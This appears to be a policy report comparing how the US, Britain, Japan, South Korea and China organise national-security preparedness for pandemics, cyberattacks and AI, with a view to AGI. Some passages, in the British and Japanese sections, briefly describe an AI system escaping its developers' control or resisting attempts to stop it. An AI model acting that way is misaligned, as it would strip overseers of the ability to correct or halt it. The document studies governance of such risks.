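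By July 2026 the administration was facing record measles cases, hantavirus on a cruise ship and an Ebola epidemic in Congo that was on course to be the largest ever. It revived the office on a small scale, borrowing Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, from the health department to run it. It also reappointed Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, to the council's staff. The White House said Brenner was there to help respond to the outbreaks, which is a different job from preparing for the next one. The office had been without staff at the end of June, when its second report to Congress was due.

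Brenner may already have left the pandemic office. On November 30 the administration made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. The Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), names no successor at the office. KFF, a health research organisation, still lists her as the office's director in *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker it updates from time to time.

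### From cyber coordinator to National Cyber Director

Obama created the cybersecurity coordinator's post in 2009 to coordinate departments that each defended their own networks. Bolton abolished it, arguing that the council already had two senior directors for cyber policy and did not need a layer above them. Critics replied that two lower-ranking officials could not settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

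In August 2018 Congress gave the critics a forum by setting up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, made up of legislators, officials and outside experts. It was named after Project Solarium, in which Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies against the Soviet Union. In March 2020, the month of Cameron's dispute with Morrison, the commission recommended a national cyber director with an office in the White House. The earlier coordinator had depended entirely on the president and had proved easy to remove. The commission wanted the Senate to confirm the director, so that the post would have standing with departments and Congress would have a stake in it.

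Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in the defence act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Under the U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director reviews agencies' yearly budget proposals, reports to Congress every year, and prepares and rehearses the government's response to major cyberattacks.

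These duties give the director less power than they appear to. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, finds that they consist only of advice and coordination. The director can tell an agency that its budget does not fit the national strategy but cannot make it change the budget. The president must approve the response plans, and the director has no authority over military, intelligence or criminal operations. The law also does not require a president to nominate anyone when the post is vacant, or to consult whoever holds it. DeBacker concludes that in these respects the director resembles the coordinator whose post Bolton abolished.

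Senate confirmation does make one legal difference. A president can delegate his own powers to a department head or a Senate-confirmed official, but not to an ordinary White House aide. DeBacker suggests, for example, that a president could authorise the cyber director to require companies to report foreign cyberattacks. Biden's first order on cybersecurity, in May 2021, left the director's role to be defined later.

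The law also created a source of friction between the director and the council's staff. The director offers the staff advice "for their consideration" and must work with the national security adviser on response plans. Biden had also already appointed a deputy national security adviser for cyber, Anne Neuberger, so the first director, Chris Inglis, shared cyber policy with a colleague who was closer to the council's meetings. Reporters wrote about rivalry between the two offices until he left in 2023.

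Inglis also began with almost no money. Congress had authorised staff but not the money to pay them, and by August 2021 the White House had found only $250,000 to hire a few people, according to *United States National Cyber Director* on Kris Yotam's wiki. An infrastructure act later that year provided $21 million. When the Senate confirmed Harry Coker as director in December 2023, the office had more than 70 staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Senate Confirms New White House Cyber Director*.

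Trump nominated Sean Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, as national cyber director less than a month after returning to office, and the Senate confirmed him on August 2, 2025. CyberScoop noted that he had far less cybersecurity experience than many previous senior federal cyber officials, but that Trump's budget proposal kept the office's funding roughly level. The administration published a national cyber strategy in March 2026. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the office reportedly led much of the drafting of Trump's June 2026 order on AI, and the council's cyber staff were not central to it. By the middle of that year, some of the office's AI specialists had recently left, and a few dozen people were covering a very large subject.

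### Why one office emptied

Little in the two laws indicates which office would last. Both directors are at the same level of the federal pay scale, but the pandemic director has a stronger right to attend council meetings, because the cyber director can attend only if the president invites him.

| | Pandemic office | Cyber office |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | December 2022 | January 2021 |
| Choice of director | President alone | President, with Senate confirmation |
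| Place on the council | Member by law | By invitation |
| Hiring | Up to 25 employees | Up to 75 outside the usual hiring and pay rules |
| Report to Congress | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency budgets | Works with officials on the president's budget | Reviews agencies' proposals each year |
| Staff in mid-2026 | One | A few dozen |

The Solarium Commission would have pointed to Senate confirmation as the difference between the two offices. A nominee for cyber director has to answer senators' questions and make promises in public, and a pandemic director does not. In his prepared statement to senators, Cairncross (2025) promised to make the office "central" to American cyber policy and to work with the council's staff. But the cyber office survived the first six months of Trump's term without a confirmed head. The pandemic post stayed vacant for well over a year because Trump did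 not want to fill it, though he could have done so in a day without Senate confirmation.

Funding only partly explains why the cyber office survived. OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks public spending, puts the office's outlays at $19 million in 2023 and estimates the same for 2025 and 2026. A regular budget lets an office keep staff when its director leaves. The pandemic office had far less continuity, with six people left by January 2025. Yet the cyber office got through its first months on $250,000 because Biden's White House wanted it to exist. A steady budget may therefore reflect political support as much as it helps an office survive.

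Support from outside government probably helped the cyber office. Banks, software companies and power utilities all want someone in the White House to call about cyberattacks, and when the Senate confirmed Cairncross, industry figures told CyberScoop what they hoped he would do. The pandemic office had defenders too, but they were mostly public health specialists and former Biden officials, and Trump had little reason to listen to them. In its reply to NOTUS, the White House was still attacking Biden's "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates".

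The frequency of incidents is a weak explanation for why the two offices fared differently. Cyberattacks happen every week and pandemics are rare, but disease outbreaks are not, and the pandemic office stayed empty through several of them before it regained one official in the summer of 2026. Stronger evidence comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. It lost about 1,000 people after early 2025, according to BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, while the hacking group Volt Typhoon was already inside American water, energy and port systems.

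CISA is hard to reconcile with any of the four explanations. It was cut even though its director's post requires Senate confirmation, it had a far larger budget than the cyber office, and it served the same industries during the same attacks. Senators objected to the cuts at Cairncross's confirmation hearing, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that he dodged their questions. By mid-2026, CISA was on its third acting director.

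Political history may explain the three cases better. Trump dismissed CISA's first director in November 2020 for vouching for the security of the election he had just lost, and his second administration closed the agency's election security programme. The pandemic office grew out of a fight over Covid-19 that he also resented. The cyber director's office was not tied to any such dispute, and Trump had chosen its director himself. DeBacker had predicted that the post's influence would depend on the director's relationship with the president. This is an inference from three cases, but it suggests that an office for AGI preparedness would be in most danger if one party came to see it as the other's project.

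The shrinking of the council's staff may also have affected pandemic and cyber policy in opposite ways. Trump's White House assigned pandemics largely to the council and then cut the people there who worked on them. In cyber policy, a weaker council staff left more room for a separate office that already had people and money. If so, the friction during Inglis's tenure came from competition with the council's staff, which the 2025 cuts reduced. A later president who rebuilt the council could bring that competition back.

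Comparing the two offices cannot show which of their differences mattered most, because they differ in confirmation, budget, constituency, incidents and political history all at once. Adding CISA to the comparison rules out only the simplest explanations. A Senate-confirmed pandemic director under a hostile president, or a cyber director without Senate confirmation under a friendly one, would help separate these factors, but neither has existed. Nearly all the evidence of divergence also comes from one administration, less than two years into its term. The cyber office's staff numbers and its part in drafting one order are weak evidence of how the government would perform in a major cyberattack, so the office's survival does not prove better preparation.

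## The British council and the risks it stopped discussing

The committee of British ministers that oversaw preparation for pandemics and other emergencies last met in February 2017, fifteen months before John Bolton merged the American pandemic directorate into a larger one. Nobody announced a change, and in July 2019 the government removed the committee from the list of cabinet committees. Throughout those years, the government ranked a flu pandemic at the top of its own register of national risks.

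### The council and its hazards subcommittee

David Cameron set up Britain's National Security Council in 2010, soon after he became prime minister, because he wanted ministers to look further ahead. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public Covid-19 inquiry, writes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the council concentrated on "threats", the official word for dangers with a malicious cause. Floods, epidemics and other "hazards" went to the council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies.

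Cameron put Oliver Letwin, a cabinet minister, in charge of the subcommittee. He told the inquiry that the job needed someone with "the ear of the Prime Minister", since only a prime minister can put the whole government behind a decision. The subcommittee gave Cameron an overview of the emergencies that might disrupt the country over the next six months, and it oversaw preparations for the main national risks, including pandemic flu. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the government added a unit to look out for viruses that might reach Britain, and its findings also went to the subcommittee.

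The officials who supported these ministers had less power. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the council's secretariat, led the national risk assessment and ran COBR, the committee that meets in a crisis. But it could only coordinate the departments, which each managed their own risks, and the health department led on pandemics. Hallett also found that the centre of government had long spent more time and money on threats than on hazards. Katharine Hammond, who directed the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, suggested this was because malicious threats seemed more alarming and easier to prevent.

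An AI system that escapes its developers' control is hard to place in this scheme. It could cause harm that nobody intended, which would make it a hazard, but it might also resist attempts to stop it, as an enemy would. If officials classed it as a hazard, it would start at a disadvantage in the competition for ministers' time.

### How the government scores a risk

The UK government ranks risks in an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments own and score the risks in their field.

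The bar for entry is low. Under a version of the rules that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, officials generally need evidence that a hazard has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, they need credible evidence that someone has the intent and the means, and that the country is vulnerable. They then score the risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the current scales:

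| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", shows how this works. Officials start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In this scenario, half the population falls ill, and health and care services face much higher demand for several years. Officials then estimate the chance of this happening within five years. (For malicious risks they look only two years ahead, because those change faster.) They put it at 5 to 25 per cent, or roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year, which scores 4 for likelihood. They also assess seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damage to the international order, and base the impact score on the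 most severe, which gives a pandemic a 5. Loss of drinking water has the same two scores, and no other catastrophic risk is as likely.

The scores help planners compare a pandemic with a power cut or a terrorist attack, but a score of 4 and 5 does not oblige any minister to hold a meeting. Hallett objected that planning around a single worst case left the government unready for anything else, and she recommended a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The 2026 register still uses reasonable worst cases, with expert panels to challenge them.

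### Exercise Cygnus and what came after

In 2016 the government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which showed that Britain's plans could not cope with one. Cameron and Letwin had left office that July. The subcommittee met for the last time the following February, and in March it gave the follow-up work to a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to coordinate 14 departments and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. From 2018 Hammond chaired the board jointly with a health department official. Its work overlapped with another flu programme that the health department had run since 2007.

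Responsibility had passed from ministers to officials, who then lost pandemic staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit, in which Britain would leave the European Union without an agreement on trade and other matters. NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 1*, a summary by an association of health service trusts, records that the inquiry heard evidence of Brexit's "adverse impact" on resilience planning. Much of the work that followed Cygnus was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

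Brexit cannot be the whole explanation, because the subcommittee stopped meeting a month before Britain formally notified the EU that it was leaving, and well before no-deal planning peaked. The departure of Cameron and Letwin, seven months before their subcommittee stopped meeting, looks at least as important, although this is an inference from the dates.

Hammond told the inquiry that ministers could have reconvened it if they had needed to, but accepted that removing it in July 2019 amounted to abolishing it. Hallett concluded that just before the pandemic no group of ministers was overseeing this work across government.

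The government let these discussions lapse even though it still considered the danger serious. According to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a body of MPs and peers, a government review in 2018 made disease and natural hazards one of six main challenges likely to shape national security over the next decade. By then the subcommittee had not met for about a year. The government's biological security strategy had a governance board that reported to a subcommittee of the council, but a questioner at a parliamentary hearing observed that the board had met twice in two years. In a December 2020 notice titled *Government failed to act on its security plans for a pandemic*, the Joint Committee said that Covid-19 had exposed "profound shortcomings" in how the government protected national security.

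More meetings would not necessarily have produced better plans. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and Letwin's subcommittee had helped carry it out for years without replacing it. The strategy dealt only with flu, and Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned it on first contact with Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. Ministers who had kept meeting might have finished the work on flu and still lacked, for example, a large-scale system for testing and tracing. They also needed people to question the plan, and Hallett found that "groupthink" often weakened the advice they got.

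She agreed with two of her expert witnesses that it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on this scale. She also warned that false alarms are costly and make people cynical about later warnings. An official preparing for AGI would face the same problem because the forecasts differ so widely.

### What ministers rebuilt

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. She wanted a single cabinet-level committee on civil emergencies, chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister, and a single group of senior officials under it. The government would reassess its emergency strategy, hold a national pandemic exercise and report to Parliament at least every three years. After each exercise it would publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. Outside "red teams" would challenge the plans, and a new statutory body, independent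 of ministers, would advise on preparedness. She also wanted the government to stop giving one department the lead on emergencies that affect the whole country.

Ministers have since restored part of what they had lost, and the council again has a subcommittee for resilience. The UK government lists, among other steps, a new crisis manual called the Amber Book and a UK Resilience Academy. It has also held Exercise Pegasus, which the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) calls the largest non-military national exercise in British history. It has published a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion. One aim for the coming year is to speed up defences against biological threats that AI makes easier to create.

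It is less clear whether anyone is checking that departments do what they promised. The government published a new National Security Strategy in June 2025. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments were responsible for what, and doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight was strong enough to keep the strategy coherent. Hallett had found similar faults in pandemic planning. The committee asked for annual updates and firmer internal accountability. It named rapid advances in AI as one of the developments that had upset old assumptions about security, but none of the main demands in its summary concerned AI, let alone AGI.

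### A chronic risk

In July 2025 the UK government published *Chronic risks analysis*, its first assessment of slower dangers. It covers 26 risks, including climate change, biodiversity loss and the use and capability of AI. The government defines chronic risks as those that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. Acute risks are sudden events that call for an emergency response. The government gives scores from 1 to 5 only to acute risks and assesses chronic ones by a separate method.

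In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all its scenarios under review (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The guide to the 2026 edition still calls AI a chronic risk. The new acute risks it describes include a failure of digital systems, attacks on data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control of an AI system.

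The chronic label suits some effects of AI, such as the slow loss of certain kinds of work, but it poorly describes a loss of control, which could begin and end within days. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, even the more gradual effects may not take many years. The government has partly allowed for this by requiring departments to show how AI worsens the acute risks they are responsible for. A department that handles cyberattacks, for instance, has to consider how AI makes them faster and easier. But no department has to write a worst case in which the AI system is itself the emergency.

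The Government Office for Science has considered more extreme possibilities. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for policymakers to test their plans against. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), these range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings rapid growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* states that it is not government policy, so departments do not have to act on it.

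### How the AI Security Institute reaches ministers

The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and test the most capable models. Its website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But by October 2026, a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was issuing the AI minister's speeches jointly with the Cabinet Office, so the institute's place in government may have changed.

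Its findings have begun to shape emergency planning. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than those governments usually plan for. The government also promised to look at how companies could report near misses, and to consider loss of control as it strengthened its cyber security bill. The risk register had no separate scenario for loss of control.

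Then, on Saturday 28 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research. A letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees, and had the letter published. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

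Burnham told the MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this a "dangerous tipping point". Some researchers prefer to use a similar threshold instead of the term AGI. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing advanced models and for cyber defence, including protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

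The institute's warning reached the prime minister quickly because he wanted to hear it. It probably helped that a cyberattack had hit the work and pensions ministry the week before, and that he suspected AI tools had made it possible. His interest may fade, though, and nothing the government announced gives the institute regular meetings with ministers or requires them to respond to its findings.

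### The four questions

Letwin's subcommittee had someone with real authority in charge and produced the six-month overview. However, nothing required it to keep meeting, and nobody had to explain to Parliament why it had stopped. Pandemic flu therefore stayed on the register, which officials updated, but dropped off the ministers' agenda.

Hallett's proposals come much closer to a standing goal. They name an owner, set dates and specify what the government must publish. They also attach a modest consequence to missing a deadline, because Parliament and an independent body with a reason to complain would see it. The three-year cycle would be far too slow for AGI, but the deadlines of three and six months after an exercise would work well with little change.

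For now, the AI committee has the strongest possible owner in Burnham, but responsibility below him is more divided. Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister, and Lord Vallance has led a prime minister's taskforce on AI since July. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented the taskforce mainly as a way of putting AI at the centre of government. Burnham also wants the new committee to pursue the benefits of AI while managing the dangers. Economic ministers will bring it proposals with dates and budgets, so preparedness could slip down the agenda even if the committee meets every month.

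Burnham's announcement did not set a schedule of meetings, require an assessment or create a duty to report to Parliament. He could add all three without legislation, for example by having the institute brief the committee every quarter and publishing a summary of what ministers decided. A successor could drop the arrangement just as easily, but would have to stop publishing a summary that MPs had come to expect.

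## Japan and South Korea: permanent technology units on the council staff

Since April 2020, Japan's National Security Council has had staff who work full time on economics and technology. In January 2024, South Korea created a deputy national security adviser post covering much the same subjects. Both arrangements have survived changes of leader, unlike the American pandemic directorate and Oliver Letwin's subcommittee, which were eventually disbanded. But they deal mostly with supply chains, technology leaks and cyberattacks, and neither council has publicly taken up AGI by name.

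### The economic unit in Tokyo

Japan set up its council in December 2013 and gave it a permanent staff, the National Security Secretariat. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, the council had met 224 times by the end of April 2020, or almost three times a month. For most of that period the Secretariat concentrated on diplomacy and defence.

Japan had an early warning that trade could be used as a weapon. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, writes that this shook Japanese decision-makers. The Secretariat got a unit for such problems only nine years later. In September 2019 officials told The Japan Times (2019) that they were considering one because of the US-China trade dispute and the arrival of 5G networks.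 By November ten people were at work, and The Japan Times cited alleged technology theft by China and cyberattacks by North Korea as the reasons.

The group became a full division in April 2020, and the government immediately involved it in the Covid-19 response, as the Indian defence institute IDSA's *Japan Digest* (2020) reported that month. A former Secretariat official writes in The Japan Journal that the division had only twenty members in July 2021, under Toshihiko Fujii from the economy ministry, with councillors on loan from the finance ministry, the internal affairs ministry and elsewhere.

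The division's largest early effect was on the rest of the government. Pacific Forum found that the division's creation prompted ministries to give economic security a higher priority, and many of them opened offices for it. The division then had contacts in each of those ministries.

### From desk to law and money

Fumio Kishida, who became prime minister in October 2021, made economic security one of his main policies. That November he launched a ministerial council on economic security and an office to draft a law, according to Amano (2023) in *Japan's Economic Statecraft*. A panel of outside experts delivered its recommendations on February 1, 2022, and parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act that May.

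Japan did not need a finished strategy before it could legislate or spend. The government put the research fund in a supplementary budget for the fiscal year that ended in March 2022, before the act passed. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research notes that the government designed the research programme in anticipation of the act. The National Security Strategy, which made economic security one of the ways to pursue national security goals, followed in December 2022.

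The division deserves only part of the credit for the law. Amano writes that people had been discussing the idea for about five years and traces it to the government of Kishida's predecessor, Yoshihide Suga. Kishida wanted a law and would probably have got one without the division. But he needed only about seven months, and the eighteen months officials had already spent on the subject must have helped.

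The act has four parts. The expert panel reviewed them in *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), its recommendations for taking economic security further:

| Part of the act | What the government does | Results reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical products | Subsidises production, stockpiles and substitutes | 16 products, 135 company plans, about ¥2.55 trillion budgeted |
| Essential infrastructure | Vets important equipment before operators install it | 257 operators in 15 sectors, 972 notifications by March 2025 |
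| Critical technologies | Pays for research and development | ¥500 billion, 51 technologies, 121 projects |
| Patents | Keeps sensitive inventions secret | 25 fields, 90 security reviews by March 2025 |

The research fund, known as the K Program, was worth about $3.6 billion at the exchange rate of July 2022. The Japan Times (2022) reported then that the government would choose technologies from 20 fields, including AI, semiconductors, hypersonic transport and cybersecurity. The legal definition of a critical technology is more revealing than the list. As Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's K Program Under Review*, a company's guide to the official documents, explains, a technology qualifies if it may become important to daily life and the economy and one of three things could then endanger the country:

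1. An outsider misuses the technology.
2. An outsider misuses information from the research.
3. Japan depends on foreign suppliers and cannot rely on them.

The National Security Council has a formal role in choosing what the fund supports. Before ministers adopt or change the list of technologies, a programme council of academics and officials must discuss it, and the National Security Council must consider how it affects economic security. Ministers adopted lists in September 2022 and August 2023 and amended the second in March 2025. The consultation requirement gives universities, companies and ministries that want the money a reason to get the list onto the National Security Council's agenda. None of the Washington or London arrangements described so far had an equivalent.

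Each lead researcher in the programme writes a self-evaluation every year, and the funding agency commissions an outside evaluation in the third year and again when the work ends. The government can increase, reduce or stop a project's funding based on the results. After about five years, the programme council considers whether to continue, amend or end each list.

### What reviewers found

The expert panel's assessment in October 2025 was mostly favourable, finding that more than half of the critical products then covered were on course to meet their targets. It also found gaps in the act, which let the government support an important product but not a service needed to use it. Japan could therefore subsidise undersea cables and still depend on foreigners to lay them. Parliament closed that gap in June 2026.

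The panel advises the government on the law it was reviewing, so it is not a detached critic. At a meeting that July on rules for the research fund, some of its members were more sceptical. One wanted the government to examine how the funding agencies had run existing projects before bringing more funds under the scheme. Others objected that a draft replacing the 20 fields with 13 broader areas had dropped "advanced computing". Officials replied that three of the new areas covered it. The government has cited an interim evaluation of the programme in planning the programme's successor, but Hamamoto could find no published results as of August 1.

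Japan also plans a think tank of up to 50 people to work with the Secretariat, with divisions for information analysis, supply chains, technology management and risk assessment, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Set Up 4-Div. Economic Security Think Tank* (2025). A second institute will specialise in technology strategy. The expert panel worried that the two would compete for people and money and recommended merging them soon.

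### Where AI fits

Japan's economic security policy treats AI mainly as something the country must be able to make or buy. To rely less on foreign cloud providers, the government designated cloud computing as a critical product, and the economy ministry used the Economic Security Promotion Act to approve subsidies of up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies that supply computing power for AI (OECD, *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act*, 2026).

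In August 2026 the Secretariat set out its ideas for the next National Security Strategy in *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (2026), a paper on the future of economic security. One of its five themes is "economic security in the age of AI and data". The Secretariat wants Japan to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China, to invest in models that control robots, and to build a trusted network of AI suppliers with friendly countries. It also wants better protection for personal data and safer supply chains for connected devices. The paper does not mention AGI or AI systems that escape their developers' control. The goal of ranking third has since spread beyond the Secretariat. On November 25 Nippon.com ran the headline *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

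Hacking is the danger from AI that has received the most official attention. When parliament amended the act in 2026, committees of both houses passed resolutions naming Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, as an example of a growing threat to economic security. The committees asked the government to examine whether the rules on essential infrastructure are adequate, according to *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*, a summary of the debates by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat that reprints the resolutions. The resolutions are not binding, but they link this task to a new clause in the law that requires the government to "promptly" study what further measures the country needs and act on the results, though it sets no date. The minister, Onoda, promised that officials vetting infrastructure equipment would use information on software flaws from the national cyber office. More recently,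 the government decided to ask American AI companies for early warning of such flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*.

An escaped AI system would fit awkwardly into this scheme. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Japanese power company, officials could treat the event as a foreign cyberattack and use the infrastructure rules. But if a Japanese company lost control of its own model, there might be no outsider, no stolen information and no foreign supplier. In all three dangers in the act's definition, the technology works as intended and the problem is who has it. The law's drafters were thinking about China and supply chains, so the law does not prompt the division to consider a failure of the technology itself.

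General AI policy belongs to another part of the government. A law passed in May 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister, and the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan that December. About six months later, it published a draft revision because the technology had advanced so quickly. In the draft, the government promises to work more closely with foreign governments and AI developers on misuse, again with Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. That six-month interval is much closer to the pace AGI would require than the nearly four years since the last National Security Strategy.

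The prime minister leads both the headquarters and the council, so the two can coordinate at the top. It is less clear whether their staffs coordinate routinely. The Secretariat's August paper describes Japan's AI policy at some length without mentioning the AI law, the headquarters or the Basic Plan. If the headquarters learned that a model had behaved dangerously, it would have no obvious set procedure for telling the council.

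### The third deputy in Seoul

South Korea has a National Security Council and, since 2013, a National Security Office that works for the president and prepares for emergencies. On January 9, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol's cabinet approved a third deputy for the office's director, who is the national security adviser. Yoon named Wang Yun-jong, his secretary for economic security, to the post the next day. Daum's *Presidential office introduces 3rd NSO deputy* (2024) describes the job as economic security and "technological supremacy" at a time of frequent supply disruptions. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s new focus on economic security reflects China, US trade concerns* (2024) describes the change as a decision to separate trade strategy from the rest of diplomacy. Under Yoon, an organisation chart from the presidential office placed the secretaries for economic security and cybersecurity below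 the new deputy.

The post remained after Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, became president in June 2025. He appointed Oh Hyun-joo, the ambassador to the Holy See, to oversee economic security and cybersecurity, and a year later replaced her with Song Ki-ho, a senior official in the office, as The Korea Times' *Lee appoints new senior secretaries for communication, civil affairs* (2026) reported. This was a harder test than Japan's division has faced, because the same party has led every Japanese government since 2020. Still, the cabinet had created the Korean post by changing the office's rules, and Lee could have removed it the same way.

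When Lee appointed Oh, he gave responsibility for AI to Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the internet company Naver, and made him a senior presidential secretary, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean president Lee Jae-myung names deputy national security, AI advisers*. By August 2026 Ha was standing vice chairman of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, the successor to a national AI committee set up under Yoon. Jie (2026), in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, reports that Ha wanted the government to concentrate on carrying out its plans. The next month the government gave the council and the science ministry new senior staff, whom Kim (2026) describes as the two working heads of the country's AI "control tower".

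The division between security and AI is less clear in practice than on an organization chart. In his first public remarks as vice chairman of the AI council, Ha warned that American export controls on the most capable AI models could return at any time. He mentioned a US restriction in June on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and argued that South Korea had to keep developing its own models, according to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Ha was raising a security concern, dependence on a foreign supplier for a critical technology, that is part of the third deputy's job.

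The deputy's record on cybersecurity is also mixed. In November 2026, after a series of attacks on banks and large companies, Lee told his cabinet that existing arrangements had "clear limitations" and asked officials to consider a powerful "cybersecurity czar". Moon (2026), in *Lee calls for 'cybersecurity czar' amid wave of cyberattacks*, found responsibility still divided among intelligence, military and civilian agencies. Experts wanted clearer authority and warned against adding another layer of bureaucracy, a concern John Bolton had also raised when he abolished the American cyber coordinator. By then, a deputy adviser with a cybersecurity secretary had been in place for almost three years. The attacks might have been worse without them, but giving officials in the president's office responsibility for cybersecurity had not settled who was in charge.

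The council does at least discuss economic security. On December 3 its standing committee, chaired by the national security adviser Wi Sung-lac, met to plan a common approach to the United States on trade and defence. Officials from the finance and trade ministries and the competition authority joined the usual members. Wi said ministries should "identify in advance issues that require attention" (Ji, 2026, *NSC convenes to align ministries on unified strategy toward US*). He could apply the same principle to AGI, but this meeting was about negotiations already under way.

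### Two owners, but not for AGI

As a standing goal for economic security, Japan's arrangement is the strongest of the cases so far. The division is responsible for the subject, the law and the research programme set review dates, and the required products include official lists and yearly progress reports. A research project can lose its funding for poor performance, but the Secretariat faces no penalty for failing to examine a new danger.

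South Korea clearly meets only the first part of the test. The third deputy is a named owner, but the announcements of 2024 and 2025 did not set a review cycle, require a report or specify any consequence for neglect.

Neither country meets any part of the test for AGI. Both councils meet in private, so ministers may have discussed AGI, but neither government has publicly made it part of its security staff's job. The people in these units are unlikely to take it up unprompted, given their backgrounds. Japan recruited the division's first members largely from economic ministries, and they produced the kind of policy one would expect from those ministries.

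Japan could change this within its existing arrangements. The Secretariat has proposed a regular check of the risks facing vital industries, including exercises with companies, and could add a scenario in which an AI system causes the disruption. Parliament could add a fourth danger to the act's definition of a critical technology, covering systems that act in ways their developers did not intend. The National Security Council would then have to consider that danger whenever ministers revised the list. Past revisions came after intervals of eleven and eighteen months, which would be too long if the shortest forecasts are right.

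## China: AI on the agenda of the Central National Security Commission

On May 30, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting at which China's Central National Security Commission listed AI among the country's security tasks. The Communist Party and the government have since addressed AI in a national emergency plan, a five-year plan and a series of technical standards. Outsiders know little about the commission's part in this, and they disagree about whether China's leaders are preparing for an AI disaster or mainly want to control the content AI systems produce.

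### A commission that seldom appears in public

The commission belongs to the Communist Party, not the government. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, considered creating such a body in 1997 after seeing the US National Security Council on a visit to Washington, but the party dropped the idea for fear of giving one man too much power. Xi revived the idea, and the party's Central Committee decided to create the commission in November 2013. The Politburo, made up of the party's two dozen or so top officials, named Xi chairman of the commission in January 2014, and the commission first met that April. His deputies are now Li Qiang, the premier; Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature; and Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides.

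The party has never published the commission's size, staffing or powers. Before May 2023, state media had publicised only three meetings, in 2014, 2018 and 2020. The commission seems to meet about once a year, but outsiders usually learn of the other meetings from local party websites that summarise Xi's orders. They have also had to guess who runs its office. Bishop (2023), in *National Security Commission meets*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese politics, thought it "quite likely" to be Cai.

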